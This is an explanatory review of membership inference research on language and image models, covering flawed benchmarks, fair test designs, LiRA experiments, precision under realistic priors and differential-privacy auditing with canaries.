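Duan and colleagues attacked Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the training set of the Pile, a public collection of text. The researchers took members from that set and non-members from the Pile's test set, and cut each passage to at most 200 words. The table gives the AUC for the largest model.

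| Source of text | Loss | Compressed length | Neighbouring texts | Min-K% | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.582 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.683 | 0.559 |
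| The whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.521 | 0.558 |

No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 against a model of any size, except on GitHub. Larger models leaked slightly more. The reference attack's AUC on the whole Pile rose from 0.511 at 160 million parameters to 0.558 at 12 billion.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the low scores. One is that the models made about one pass over a huge amount of text. When the researchers attacked copies of Pythia saved during training, the AUC generally rose in the first few thousand steps and then fell as the model trained on more text. In another family of models, attacks did better when the developers had made more passes over the same data.

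The other reason is that members and non-members overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared in the training data, compared with 39.3% for arXiv and 76.9% for GitHub. The model had therefore trained on large parts of many non-members.

To test this explanation, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, and the attacks did much better. But this filter also selects unusual texts. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked the filtered data with a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and never queries the language model.

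| Source of text | Best attack, ordinary non-members | Best attack, low-overlap non-members | Word counts alone, low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.539 |
| PubMed Central | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.555 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| GitHub | 0.690 | 0.908 | 0.860 |

On the medical papers, word counts did almost as well as the best attack, so the higher score there is poor evidence of leakage. Duan and colleagues themselves advise against filtering a benchmark this way. Even the GitHub result with ordinary non-members is doubtful, because word counts alone had an AUC of 0.679 on GitHub after a milder filter from the same researchers, compared with 0.507 on an unfiltered random split.

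### When is a text a member?

Overlap also makes it unclear what should count as a member. Someone who wants to know a company's plans learns as much from "Q2 2025 release" as from "Product launch in Q2, 2025", but only one of these may be in the training data.

Duan and colleagues altered member passages and ran the attacks again, using a threshold that would mislabel 10% of ordinary non-members as members. When they replaced one token with a random one, the reference attack labelled fewer than 1% of the passages as members. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, it labelled 4.0% of the arXiv passages and 8.2% of the Wikipedia passages as members. A tester could therefore conclude that a sensitive passage was not in the training data even though the model had trained on a nearly identical version.

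Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks they studied often labelled non-members as members when those non-members closely resembled a member. They argue that such attacks can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but not which of those records it trained on.

### False successes

Several papers had reported much higher AUCs, above 0.8. Most developers of large language models don't publish a random held-out set, so the researchers had collected non-members afterwards, usually from text that appeared after the model's training cut-off. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later.

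*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight such datasets with "blind" attacks, which never query the target model. A blind attack did better than the best published attack on every dataset.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
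| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

A single clue was often enough to tell members from non-members. On WikiMIA, checking whether every date in the text was before 2023 identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. In the test that compared one month of arXiv papers with all earlier ones, the blind attack labelled a paper as a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, and produced no false positives. For Project Gutenberg, the clue was a change in the format of the information at the start of its books, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html".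 In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions were machine translations into English, so a Russian letter in a caption suggested a member.

The published attacks may have detected some real leakage, but these datasets can't show it. Duan and colleagues measured the effect of dates by replacing the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards. The reference attack's AUC on the same 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

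### Fairer tests

Meeus and colleagues recommend that developers set aside a random part of the data before training. On the Pile's random split, word counts predicted membership at close to chance for most sources. The researchers then ran eleven attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a lightly filtered version of the split without GitHub. Every AUC was between 0.468 and 0.539, including those of five recent attacks that had scored higher on flawed datasets.

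Another remedy is to plant random, unique passages in the training data and use other passages generated the same way as the non-members. Meeus and colleagues used passages that other researchers had planted in CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reference attack's AUC was 0.542 for passages that appeared 10 times, 0.617 for 100 times and 0.704 for 1,000 times. Planted passages have little overlap with other text, but they are more unusual than ordinary writing and may be easier to detect.

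Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off when a finished model has no held-out set. On arXiv papers from neighbouring months, the word-count classifier's AUC was 0.534, down from 0.69 on an earlier arXiv dataset, and the attacks scored close to chance. This method works only if the source publishes often and the tester knows the cut-off date. Even a one-month gap can matter, since Das and colleagues' blind attack still narrowly beat the best real attack on the neighbouring-month dataset.

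*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get a fair split of members and non-members from some existing models. Pythia's developers shuffled the training data and published copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, the texts it had already been trained on are members, and the texts used later in training are non-members. Because of the shuffling, both groups come from the same population. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance.

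The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52. The test also left out the single-reference attack, which had done best in Duan and colleagues' tests on data other than GitHub.

### What thousands of shadow models revealed

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacks had failed because they lacked shadow models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. For each attack, they took a pool of texts and trained each model on a random half of it, up to 50 million texts.

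They then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models. Doubling that to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. To imitate normal practice, they trained each model for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
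| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat chance at every size, so these models leaked membership information. But no AUC in the table reaches 0.7, even though the attacker had far more computing power than most real attackers would.

The researchers had expected similar scores at every model size, because the training set grew with the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs, or the rule for choosing the amount of data, may explain the uneven results. When they fixed the training set at about 8.3 million texts, LiRA identified more members as the models grew.

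Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full training set. It was 0.744 when the researchers trained the same design twice on half of the data, keeping the total amount of training the same. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last. At very low false-positive rates, however, extra passes sometimes reduced the share of members identified.

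Training for one pass over a smaller dataset could also make attacks more successful. An attack on the 140-million-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.753 when the model was trained on about a million texts, far fewer than usual for its size.

LiRA tended to do better on longer texts and on texts used late in training. Its guesses about individual texts were unstable, and changing only the order of the training data could turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

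### Membership inference and extraction

An extraction attack tries to make a model reproduce text from its training data, which can include text the attacker doesn't have. A membership inference attack starts with a candidate text and reveals only whether the model trained on it. Researchers often treat success at either attack as a sign that the model has memorised some of its training data.

Hayes and colleagues compared membership inference with extraction on the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model. Of these texts, 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the most extractable member, this probability was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it.

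They report no correlation between a text's membership inference risk and its extraction risk. This was a weak test, since none of the texts was realistically extractable. The results do show that a model can reveal a text's membership without being likely to reproduce it, so a failed extraction attack is not evidence that membership is private.

### Weak attacks or little leakage?

The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew how much each document had changed the model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the same data in the same order, except for the documents they planted. For comparison, they used the model from the institute's original run, which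 had not trained on those documents.

The researchers made 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to plant. Their main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model had not trained on either document before and the researchers planted one document once.

Planting a document raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, making each token about 2.2% more probable. The planted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The model had therefore leaked information about its training data, but attacks without a reference model barely detected the leak. The loss threshold had an AUC of 0.519, and the best of these attacks reached 0.566.

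Using the twin as a reference raised the AUC to 0.767. A real attacker would not have an exact twin, but a model trained on the same data in a different order gave 0.745. The public version from before this training stage gave only 0.603. Much of the low-compute attacks' failure was therefore due to the attacks themselves, so a score near 0.5 from a loss threshold is poor evidence that training on a text had no detectable effect on the model.

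Even with the twin, the attack identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The average effect was small compared with its variation between pairs (standard deviation 0.0309). Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised the share to 8.8%, and also using a separate threshold for each source raised it to 31.4%. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were much easier to identify than scientific papers.

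Attacks on a long document that a model trains on once therefore score near chance in large part because the model leaks little about it. This conclusion is less certain for other attacks and models, because Banaei and colleagues studied one fairly small model and did not test attacks that use its weights or internal activity.

The effect also faded as training continued. Documents seen in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their initial effect. Later training to make the model follow instructions left 89% of the average effect, but the AUC with the twin fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

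### Repeated texts and fine-tuned models

Chance-level results on pretraining data don't carry over to texts that a model trains on many times. Banaei and colleagues planted some scientific papers more than once. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack with the twin identified 6% of papers planted once, 14% of those planted twice, 41% of those planted four times and 79% of those planted eight times. These figures are rough because each repeated group had only about 100 pairs.

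Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, and Hayes and colleagues found more leakage under those conditions. Duan and colleagues note that earlier successful attacks on language models usually targeted models trained for more than ten passes over their data. Meeus and colleagues add that fine-tuning data, such as legal or medical text, are more likely to be sensitive.

A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on patients' notes therefore can't rely on the near-chance scores of attacks on Pythia. But it can run a fair test much more easily than the original model's developer could. It can hold out a random set of patients before fine-tuning, and it may be able to train shadow models because each one needs only the fine-tuning stage.

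### Testing a whole collection

As with images, weak evidence about single documents can add up across a collection. In 2024, Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which combines the scores of many suspected training texts and compares them with the scores of held-out texts from the same source.

Banaei and colleagues measured how many texts such a test might need. Let d be the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs is approximately

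n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)².

With the twin as the reference, d was 0.71, so 13 matched pairs were enough. It took 14 pairs with the model retrained in a different order as the reference, and 87 with the public version from before the training stage.

The test fails if the two groups come from different sources. Most of the planted text was from arXiv, and even unplanted arXiv papers gained 0.0421 per token, which is more than the 0.0232 advantage that planted arXiv papers had over their partners. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unplanted arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and adding more papers would not correct this.

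### Why these attacks can't prove training use

Authors and publishers have sued AI developers for training on their work without permission, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can't provide convincing proof against a commercial model. The accuser would have to show that the attack would rarely flag the text if the model had not been trained on it. That requires knowing how the same model would behave if trained without the text, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain the model.

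Zhang and colleagues also reject the usual substitutes. Texts from after the cut-off may differ in date and topic. Texts from just before it may be similar enough, but none of them would be members if the developer had collected that source months earlier.

Maini and colleagues suggested comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues respond with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Publishing a text changes what other people write, so the unpublished alternative is not a fair comparison.

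Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from randomly chosen strings planted in the training data, from watermarks, and from long passages that a model reproduces word for word. Their objection is much weaker when developers test their own models, because developers know the training data and can hold out a random part of it.

Individual accusations are still difficult even when the false-positive rate is known. Banaei and colleagues used a procedure designed to keep wrong accusations to about 5% of the total. Their better version of the twin attack identified about 54 of the 4,832 members when half of the candidate documents were members, and almost none when 5% or fewer were.

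## How far can an above-chance result be trusted?

An above-chance score on a fair test shows that the model leaks membership information, but not that anyone could use the leak against a particular person. Several researchers argue that standard tests exaggerate this danger, even when members and non-members come from the same distribution. Testers usually make half of the candidates members, set the attacker's threshold using the true membership labels, and run the attack once. Many also attack models that overfit more than a commercial product would.

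### Why rare members make guesses less reliable

In the original LiRA experiments, the attack caught 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision also depends on the membership prior π, the share of candidates who are members:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table applies these two rates to 100,000 candidates.

| Share of candidates who are members | Members caught | Non-members wrongly flagged | Precision |
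|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,200 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 840 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 100 | 8% |

A "member" guess multiplies the odds that a candidate is a member by the attack's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, which is 84 here. For 95% of its "member" guesses to be correct, an attack needs a ratio of 19 if 50% of candidates are members, 171 if 10% are, and 1,881 if 1% are.

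In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers should use realistic priors. They give the example of a model trained on patients admitted to hospital during an epidemic, where the candidates could include everyone else in the city. They also show that membership advantage can be misleading in such cases. With an epsilon of 5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, differential privacy allows an advantage of up to 0.98, which looks like a complete breach. But with 100 non-members for every member, precision could not exceed about 50%.

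In one set of experiments on shopping records, the precision of a loss threshold fell from 73% with equal numbers of members and non-members to 21% with ten non-members per member. About 960 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of zero, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate much below 10%.

Their own attack, Morgan, was much more precise. It adds slight random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises, since training tends to leave members near a low point of the loss. It also ignores records with extremely low losses, because many non-members have them too. With ten non-members per member, Morgan had a precision of 97.5% on shopping records and 93.0% on news articles, but it found only about 8 of 10,000 members in each case. The models had also overfitted, with perfect accuracy on training records but only 71% on new shopping records and 84% on new articles.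 Against models trained with differential privacy, no attack had a precision above about 17% at the same ratio of non-members to members.

A low prior therefore makes positive results less trustworthy at loose thresholds than at strict ones. According to figures collected in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, LiRA caught 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Its precision would be about 96% even if only one candidate in a hundred were a member. However, an outsider would have difficulty finding a threshold that strict without knowing which candidates are members.

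### LiRA against models that overfit less

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested LiRA under several of these restrictions at once. They trained 256 models for each combination of training method and dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, shopping histories and photographs of German traffic signs). Each model was the target in turn, and the attacker set the threshold using only the other 255 models, taking the median of their best thresholds.

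The baseline models used the original LiRA training method. On CIFAR-10, their average loss was 71 times as high on new photographs as on training ones, and LiRA exploits this difference in confidence. The models still seemed to generalise well when judged by accuracy, which was 99.9% on training photographs and 93.6% on new ones.

The researchers trained a second set of models with stronger measures against overfitting. They increased the penalty on large weights and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. For photographs, they also altered the training images in more varied ways. On CIFAR-10, these measures cut the loss ratio to 1.9 and raised accuracy on new photographs slightly, to 94.1%. A third set added transfer learning, here by fine-tuning a network already trained on ImageNet, and accuracy rose to 97.0%.

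At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of members in the baseline CIFAR-10 models, 2.7% with the measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when transfer learning was added to those measures. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 15.8%, 3.1% and 2.4%. The researchers still set thresholds using the target's true membership labels, so the decline came from the changes in training.

Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, found a similar effect. At the same false-positive rate, LiRA identified 19.6% of members when the target had trained on unaltered photographs, but only 0.18% when the training combined several kinds of alteration. The target's accuracy on new photographs rose from 76.6% to 89.2%. Stopping training early also protected members but made the target less accurate.

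### What happens without the answers

Jebreel and colleagues then measured precision at a much stricter false-positive rate of 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 target had about 25,000 non-members, so this rate allowed no false positives. A tester who used the target's labels to set the threshold would therefore always measure 100% precision. The next table shows the precision when the attacker set the threshold from the other models instead.

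| Data and training | Members caught | Precision if 1 in 10 are members | Precision if 1 in 100 are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, also transfer learning | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 4.67% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 0.30% | 93.7% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100, also transfer learning | 0.24% | 89.5% | 64.6% |
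| Shopping, baseline | 0.52% | 98.8% | 89.9% |
| Shopping, less overfitting | 0.02% | 81.1% | 57.7% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 0.03% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
| Traffic signs, also transfer learning | 0.04% | 32.5% | 26.2% |

The attack remained precise against the overfitted CIFAR models even when members were rare, but it caught few members of the other models' training sets and its guesses there were less reliable. The attacker's threshold also failed to produce the intended false-positive rate. For the less overfitted CIFAR-10 models, the actual rate averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. One or two targets with very high rates would produce that pattern.

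These precision figures are rough because they depend on a handful of errors. An attack that catches 0.22% of members catches about 56 photographs. If it makes no false positives, its measured precision is 100% at any prior, but a single false positive among 25,000 non-members would lower that to about 36% at a prior of one in a hundred. The averages in the table therefore combine targets on which the attack made no mistakes with targets on which it made one or more, and an outsider would not know which kind they were attacking.

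The results also depend on the version of LiRA. The table uses the version that estimates a separate spread of scores for each record. Estimating one spread for all records worked better on the less overfitted CIFAR-10 models, where it caught 0.64% of members with a precision of 96.7% at a prior of one in ten. It did slightly worse than the version in the table on the corresponding CIFAR-100 models.

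The attack queried the model with each photograph in its original form and with mirrored and shifted copies, but the new training also used rotations, colour changes and mixtures of images. An attacker who added those to the queries might recover some of the lost signal, as earlier attackers did with shifted copies.

### Would another run flag the same records?

Jebreel and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the measures against overfitting, changing only the random numbers used in training. They counted a photograph as flagged in a run if the attack caught it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At the strict threshold, 4,833 photographs were flagged in at least one run, but only 367 of them (7.6%) were flagged in all 12. Adding four runs with different training settings or network designs reduced the share flagged in every run to 2.5%.

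Requiring all 12 runs to agree is a severe test, because the share of photographs that every run flags cannot rise as the tester adds runs. Any two runs agreed on about half of the photographs that either one flagged. The rule for flagging was also loose, since the attack had to catch a photograph in only one of 128 models, possibly by luck. But stricter rules did not produce a stable group either. When the attack had to catch a photograph in at least half of the models trained on it, with no false positives, no photograph qualified in all 12 runs.

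LiRA's ranking of the photographs varied less between runs than its lists did. Jebreel and colleagues scored each photograph by how far its typical likelihood ratio rose when it was in the training data. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.83, and two runs typically shared 330 of their 500 most exposed photographs. A photograph in the top 1% in one run but not in another was still in the other's top 6% about 90% of the time. They therefore recommend LiRA for ranking records by risk, rather than for picking out a small group from a single run.

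In their study of combined attacks, Wang and colleagues measured a different source of variation by keeping the target model fixed and repeating each attack with new random choices, such as which records trained the shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 10%, two runs of the same attack shared, on average, less than 40% of the members they caught. (Jebreel and colleagues cite this result as if it applied at 0.1%.) The loss threshold was the exception because it involves no random choices.

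Different attacks agreed even less. Wang and colleagues compared the members that each attack caught in all six of its runs, and the overlap between attacks was generally below 10%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, most attacks consistently caught fewer than 10 of the 15,000 members. LiRA had only 20 shadow models in these tests, but adding more made its results just slightly more consistent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a single attack understates the risk, and Jebreel and colleagues conclude that a single run is a poor guide to which records are vulnerable. A tester who runs one attack once therefore should not assume that the flagged records are the most exposed or that the others are safe.

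Agreement between runs makes a guess more reliable. When Wang and colleagues counted only records that an attack flagged in every run, precision exceeded 95% for three attacks, including LiRA. But precision depends on the share of members among the candidates, which was half in their test. If only a tenth were members, a precision of 95% would fall to 68%. The researchers also used the true labels to set every threshold, which an outsider could not do.

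### The case that membership inference is a weak threat

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, from March 2026, goes further and calls these attacks a weak privacy threat under realistic conditions. Its three authors also worked on the LiRA study with Khalil, so the two papers are not independent. The review sets five conditions for a genuine threat:

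- The data must allow an attacker to learn something sensitive from membership.
- The target's accuracy on training data must be no more than 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data.
- The target must be nearly as accurate as the best models for its task.
- The attack must have at least 95% precision when a tenth of the candidates are members.
- The attack must be affordable.

The review examined 61 combinations of attack and dataset, covering 13 attacks. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used overfitted targets. Of the 50 with a reported accuracy on new data, 38 used targets that were not competitive. Only 16 of the 61, including most of the tests of LiRA and RMIA, met the precision condition, and no attack met all the conditions.

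This is good evidence that researchers have often chosen easy targets. It is weaker evidence that the attacks would fail on better ones, because a missing or unrealistic test does not show how an attack would perform in a realistic one. The review's condition on computation is also debatable. Under it, any attack that needs two or more extra models counts as computationally demanding, and an attack that takes as much computation as training the target counts as disproportionate. But Jebreel and colleagues trained all 256 of their baseline CIFAR-10 models in about 29 hours, which may be practical for someone attacking a small model, though not a large one.

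The review's main argument depends on how much of the population the training set covers. If it covers everyone, membership is already known. If it covers only some people, someone outside it may share the attributes the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being a member. This argument is strongest when the attacker knows only a few common facts, such as age and postcode, and much weaker for a chest X-ray or a long set of blood results, which probably belongs to only one person. With such records, membership in the training set of a model like SCORPIO, which was trained only on cancer patients, would reveal the diagnosis even though the data omit most people with cancer.

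The review advises developers to avoid defences such as differential privacy unless their data meet its conditions for disclosure, because even a 1% drop in accuracy could matter when doctors use the model to diagnose rare diseases. It also suggests that regulators may be overestimating the risk.

The earlier *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought* (Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos, 2023) also found well-generalised models robust, but it used plain accuracy on balanced groups, a measure that can miss a few highly exposed people.

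### Why an auditor might still use the stronger test

A developer auditing a model often wants to know the most an attacker could learn. Thresholds set with the true membership labels give an upper limit on how well one attack can do, and Jebreel and colleagues accept this use of LiRA. A released model may also remain available for years, while attackers could develop better methods or obtain part of the membership list.

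The developer does not know the attacker's prior either. It may be tiny for someone searching a whole city, but if a hospital trained its model on half of its patients, a colleague who knows that a person was a patient there has a prior of 50%. A developer can report the true-positive and false-positive rates so that readers can calculate the precision for whichever prior seems realistic.

A person's risk can be stable even when single runs produce different lists of the most exposed records. Jebreel and colleagues say that variation between runs does not make any particular released model safe. By training 200 models per dataset, Knolle and colleagues identified patients whose risk was consistently high. Using more models makes the ranking steadier. When Jebreel and colleagues used 256 models per run, about 4,157 of the 5,000 most exposed CIFAR-10 photographs were the same in two runs. Agreement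 was almost complete when Carlini and colleagues compared two sets of 100,000 models in an earlier experiment with deleted images. The training methods differed, so the number of models may not explain the whole improvement.

### Where the two sides disagree

One factual disagreement is about how much well-trained models reveal about their most exposed members. Jebreel and colleagues found little leakage on average from models with strong measures against overfitting. Knolle and colleagues also took steps against overfitting, but still found highly exposed patients. Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray classifiers used a form of transfer learning, and some of them still exposed many patients. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by applying Jebreel and colleagues' training methods to medical data, scoring each patient separately, and repeating the experiment with new sets of models.

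The other disagreement is about the purpose of the test, and more experiments would not settle it. The critical review's standard is whether an outsider could establish membership almost beyond doubt at a reasonable cost. An attack with 46% precision fails that standard because the person can plausibly deny being in the dataset. An auditor may care more about how much the model changes what an attacker believes. Raising the probability that someone was in a cancer dataset from 1% to 46% could lead an employer or insurer to treat that person differently.

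## What gives stronger evidence than a chance-level score?

Privacy audits and mathematical proofs of differential privacy both give stronger evidence than a chance-level score. An audit uses an attack's results to calculate a minimum value for epsilon, the number that limits how much one record can change the outcome of training, while a proof gives a maximum value. A chance-level score adds almost nothing, because an attack that is right half the time implies only that epsilon is at least zero, which is true of every training procedure.

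### From an attack to a lower bound

Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so an attack's two rates imply that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

On Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. If δ is zero, epsilon must be at least ln(0.084 / 0.001), or 4.4. The same attack had a balanced accuracy of 63.8%, which implies only that epsilon is at least ln(0.638 / 0.362), or 0.57. An auditor who looked only at balanced accuracy could still believe a claim that epsilon was 1. The bound at 0.1% FPR is higher because differential privacy limits the ratio of true to false positive rates at every threshold, and this attack's ratio is highest among its most confident guesses.

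Even 4.4 is only a lower bound on epsilon. Carlini and colleagues trained these models without differential privacy, so no proof gives an upper bound, and a better attack could raise the lower one.

An attack that is good at recognising non-members also gives a lower bound on ε. When δ is zero, the bound is ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)). Chen and colleagues also measure this ability, as the share of non-members an attack correctly identifies while missing very few members. They have in mind uses such as copyright screening, where missing a work may be worse than raising a false alarm.

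### Allowing for luck

Both rates are estimates, and a small error in a tiny FPR changes the bound a lot, so an auditor uses the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that the counts plausibly allow. The standard way to calculate these limits from the numbers of successes and trials is the Clopper–Pearson interval.

With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA's rates would mean 2,100 correct detections and 25 false alarms. At 95% confidence, the true TPR could be as low as 8.1% and the true FPR as high as 0.15%, which lowers the bound on epsilon from 4.4 to 4.0. With only 1,000 of each, the same rates would mean 84 correct detections and one false alarm, and the bound would be about 2.5.

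These calculations treat every guess as an independent trial. But guesses about a single model are not independent, because they all depend on the same training run, as Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) point out in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. The older solution is to train many models, some with the record and some without, and make one guess about each.

That takes a lot of computing, and the number of models limits how high the bound can go. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained 500 models of each kind. Even a perfect attack would have shown, with 99% confidence, only that the TPR was at least 98.9% and the FPR at most 1.1%, so their lower bound on epsilon could not exceed 4.54. By the same calculation, a perfect attack would need about 15,800 models of each kind to show that epsilon is at least 8.

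### Records chosen to be easy to detect

Differential privacy has to hold for every possible record, so an auditor can plant the records most likely to leak. Jagielski and colleagues replaced between one and eight training records with copies of a single crafted record, then tested whether the copies had a detectable effect on the trained model. Replacing k records means applying the definition k times, so they divided the resulting bound by k.

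Earlier attacks of this kind were designed to push the model as hard as possible, but DP-SGD caps how hard each record can push. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing photographs, such an attack gave a bound of at most 0.11 when the researchers kept the cap but added no noise, even though training without noise has no formal privacy guarantee. Jagielski and colleagues instead crafted a record that pushes the model in the direction in which ordinary records vary least, where even a small push is noticeable.

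In one test on shopping records, the proved upper bound on epsilon was 4. The crafted record gave a lower bound of 0.46, while ordinary membership inference gave 0.04. If epsilon were 0.04, no attacker could have a balanced accuracy above 51%. A tester who took the ordinary attack's near-chance result as a measurement of epsilon would have underestimated it by a factor of more than ten.

Developers usually set a model's starting weights at random, which also made the crafted record harder to detect. With a proved epsilon of 8 on Fashion-MNIST, the best bound was 1.90 when every model started from the same weights and 0.53 with the usual random start. The proofs for DP-SGD don't account for this randomness, so they may understate the privacy of a model whose starting weights are secret.

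Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, tested how much the result depends on the attacker's powers. One algorithm creates two datasets that differ in a single record, and another guesses which one the model was trained on. The attackers ranged from one that could only query the finished model to one that could watch every training step and insert gradients of its choice (a gradient is the weight change computed from a record). For handwritten digits with a proved epsilon of 2, the strongest attacker's lower bound on epsilon matched the proof, so nobody can prove a smaller epsilon for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker attacker. The bound was much lower for realistic attackers, either because the finished model leaks less to them or because their attacks were not good enough.

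A later paper, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), audited the individual steps of DP-SGD to draw conclusions about the whole run. Steinke and colleagues describe its strongest canary as an artificial gradient that is zero for every weight except one chosen at random. Ordinary records rarely produce a similar gradient, so the canary is easy to trace.

### An audit in one training run

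Few developers can train a large model hundreds of times just to test it. Steinke and colleagues therefore plant many canaries in one model:

1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a fair coin for each. Canaries that come up heads join the ordinary training data, and the rest stay out.
2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score. An auditor with only the final model measures how far training reduced the loss on the canary. One who can see every step measures how closely each change to the weights matches the canary's gradient, and adds up the results.
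4. The auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the others.

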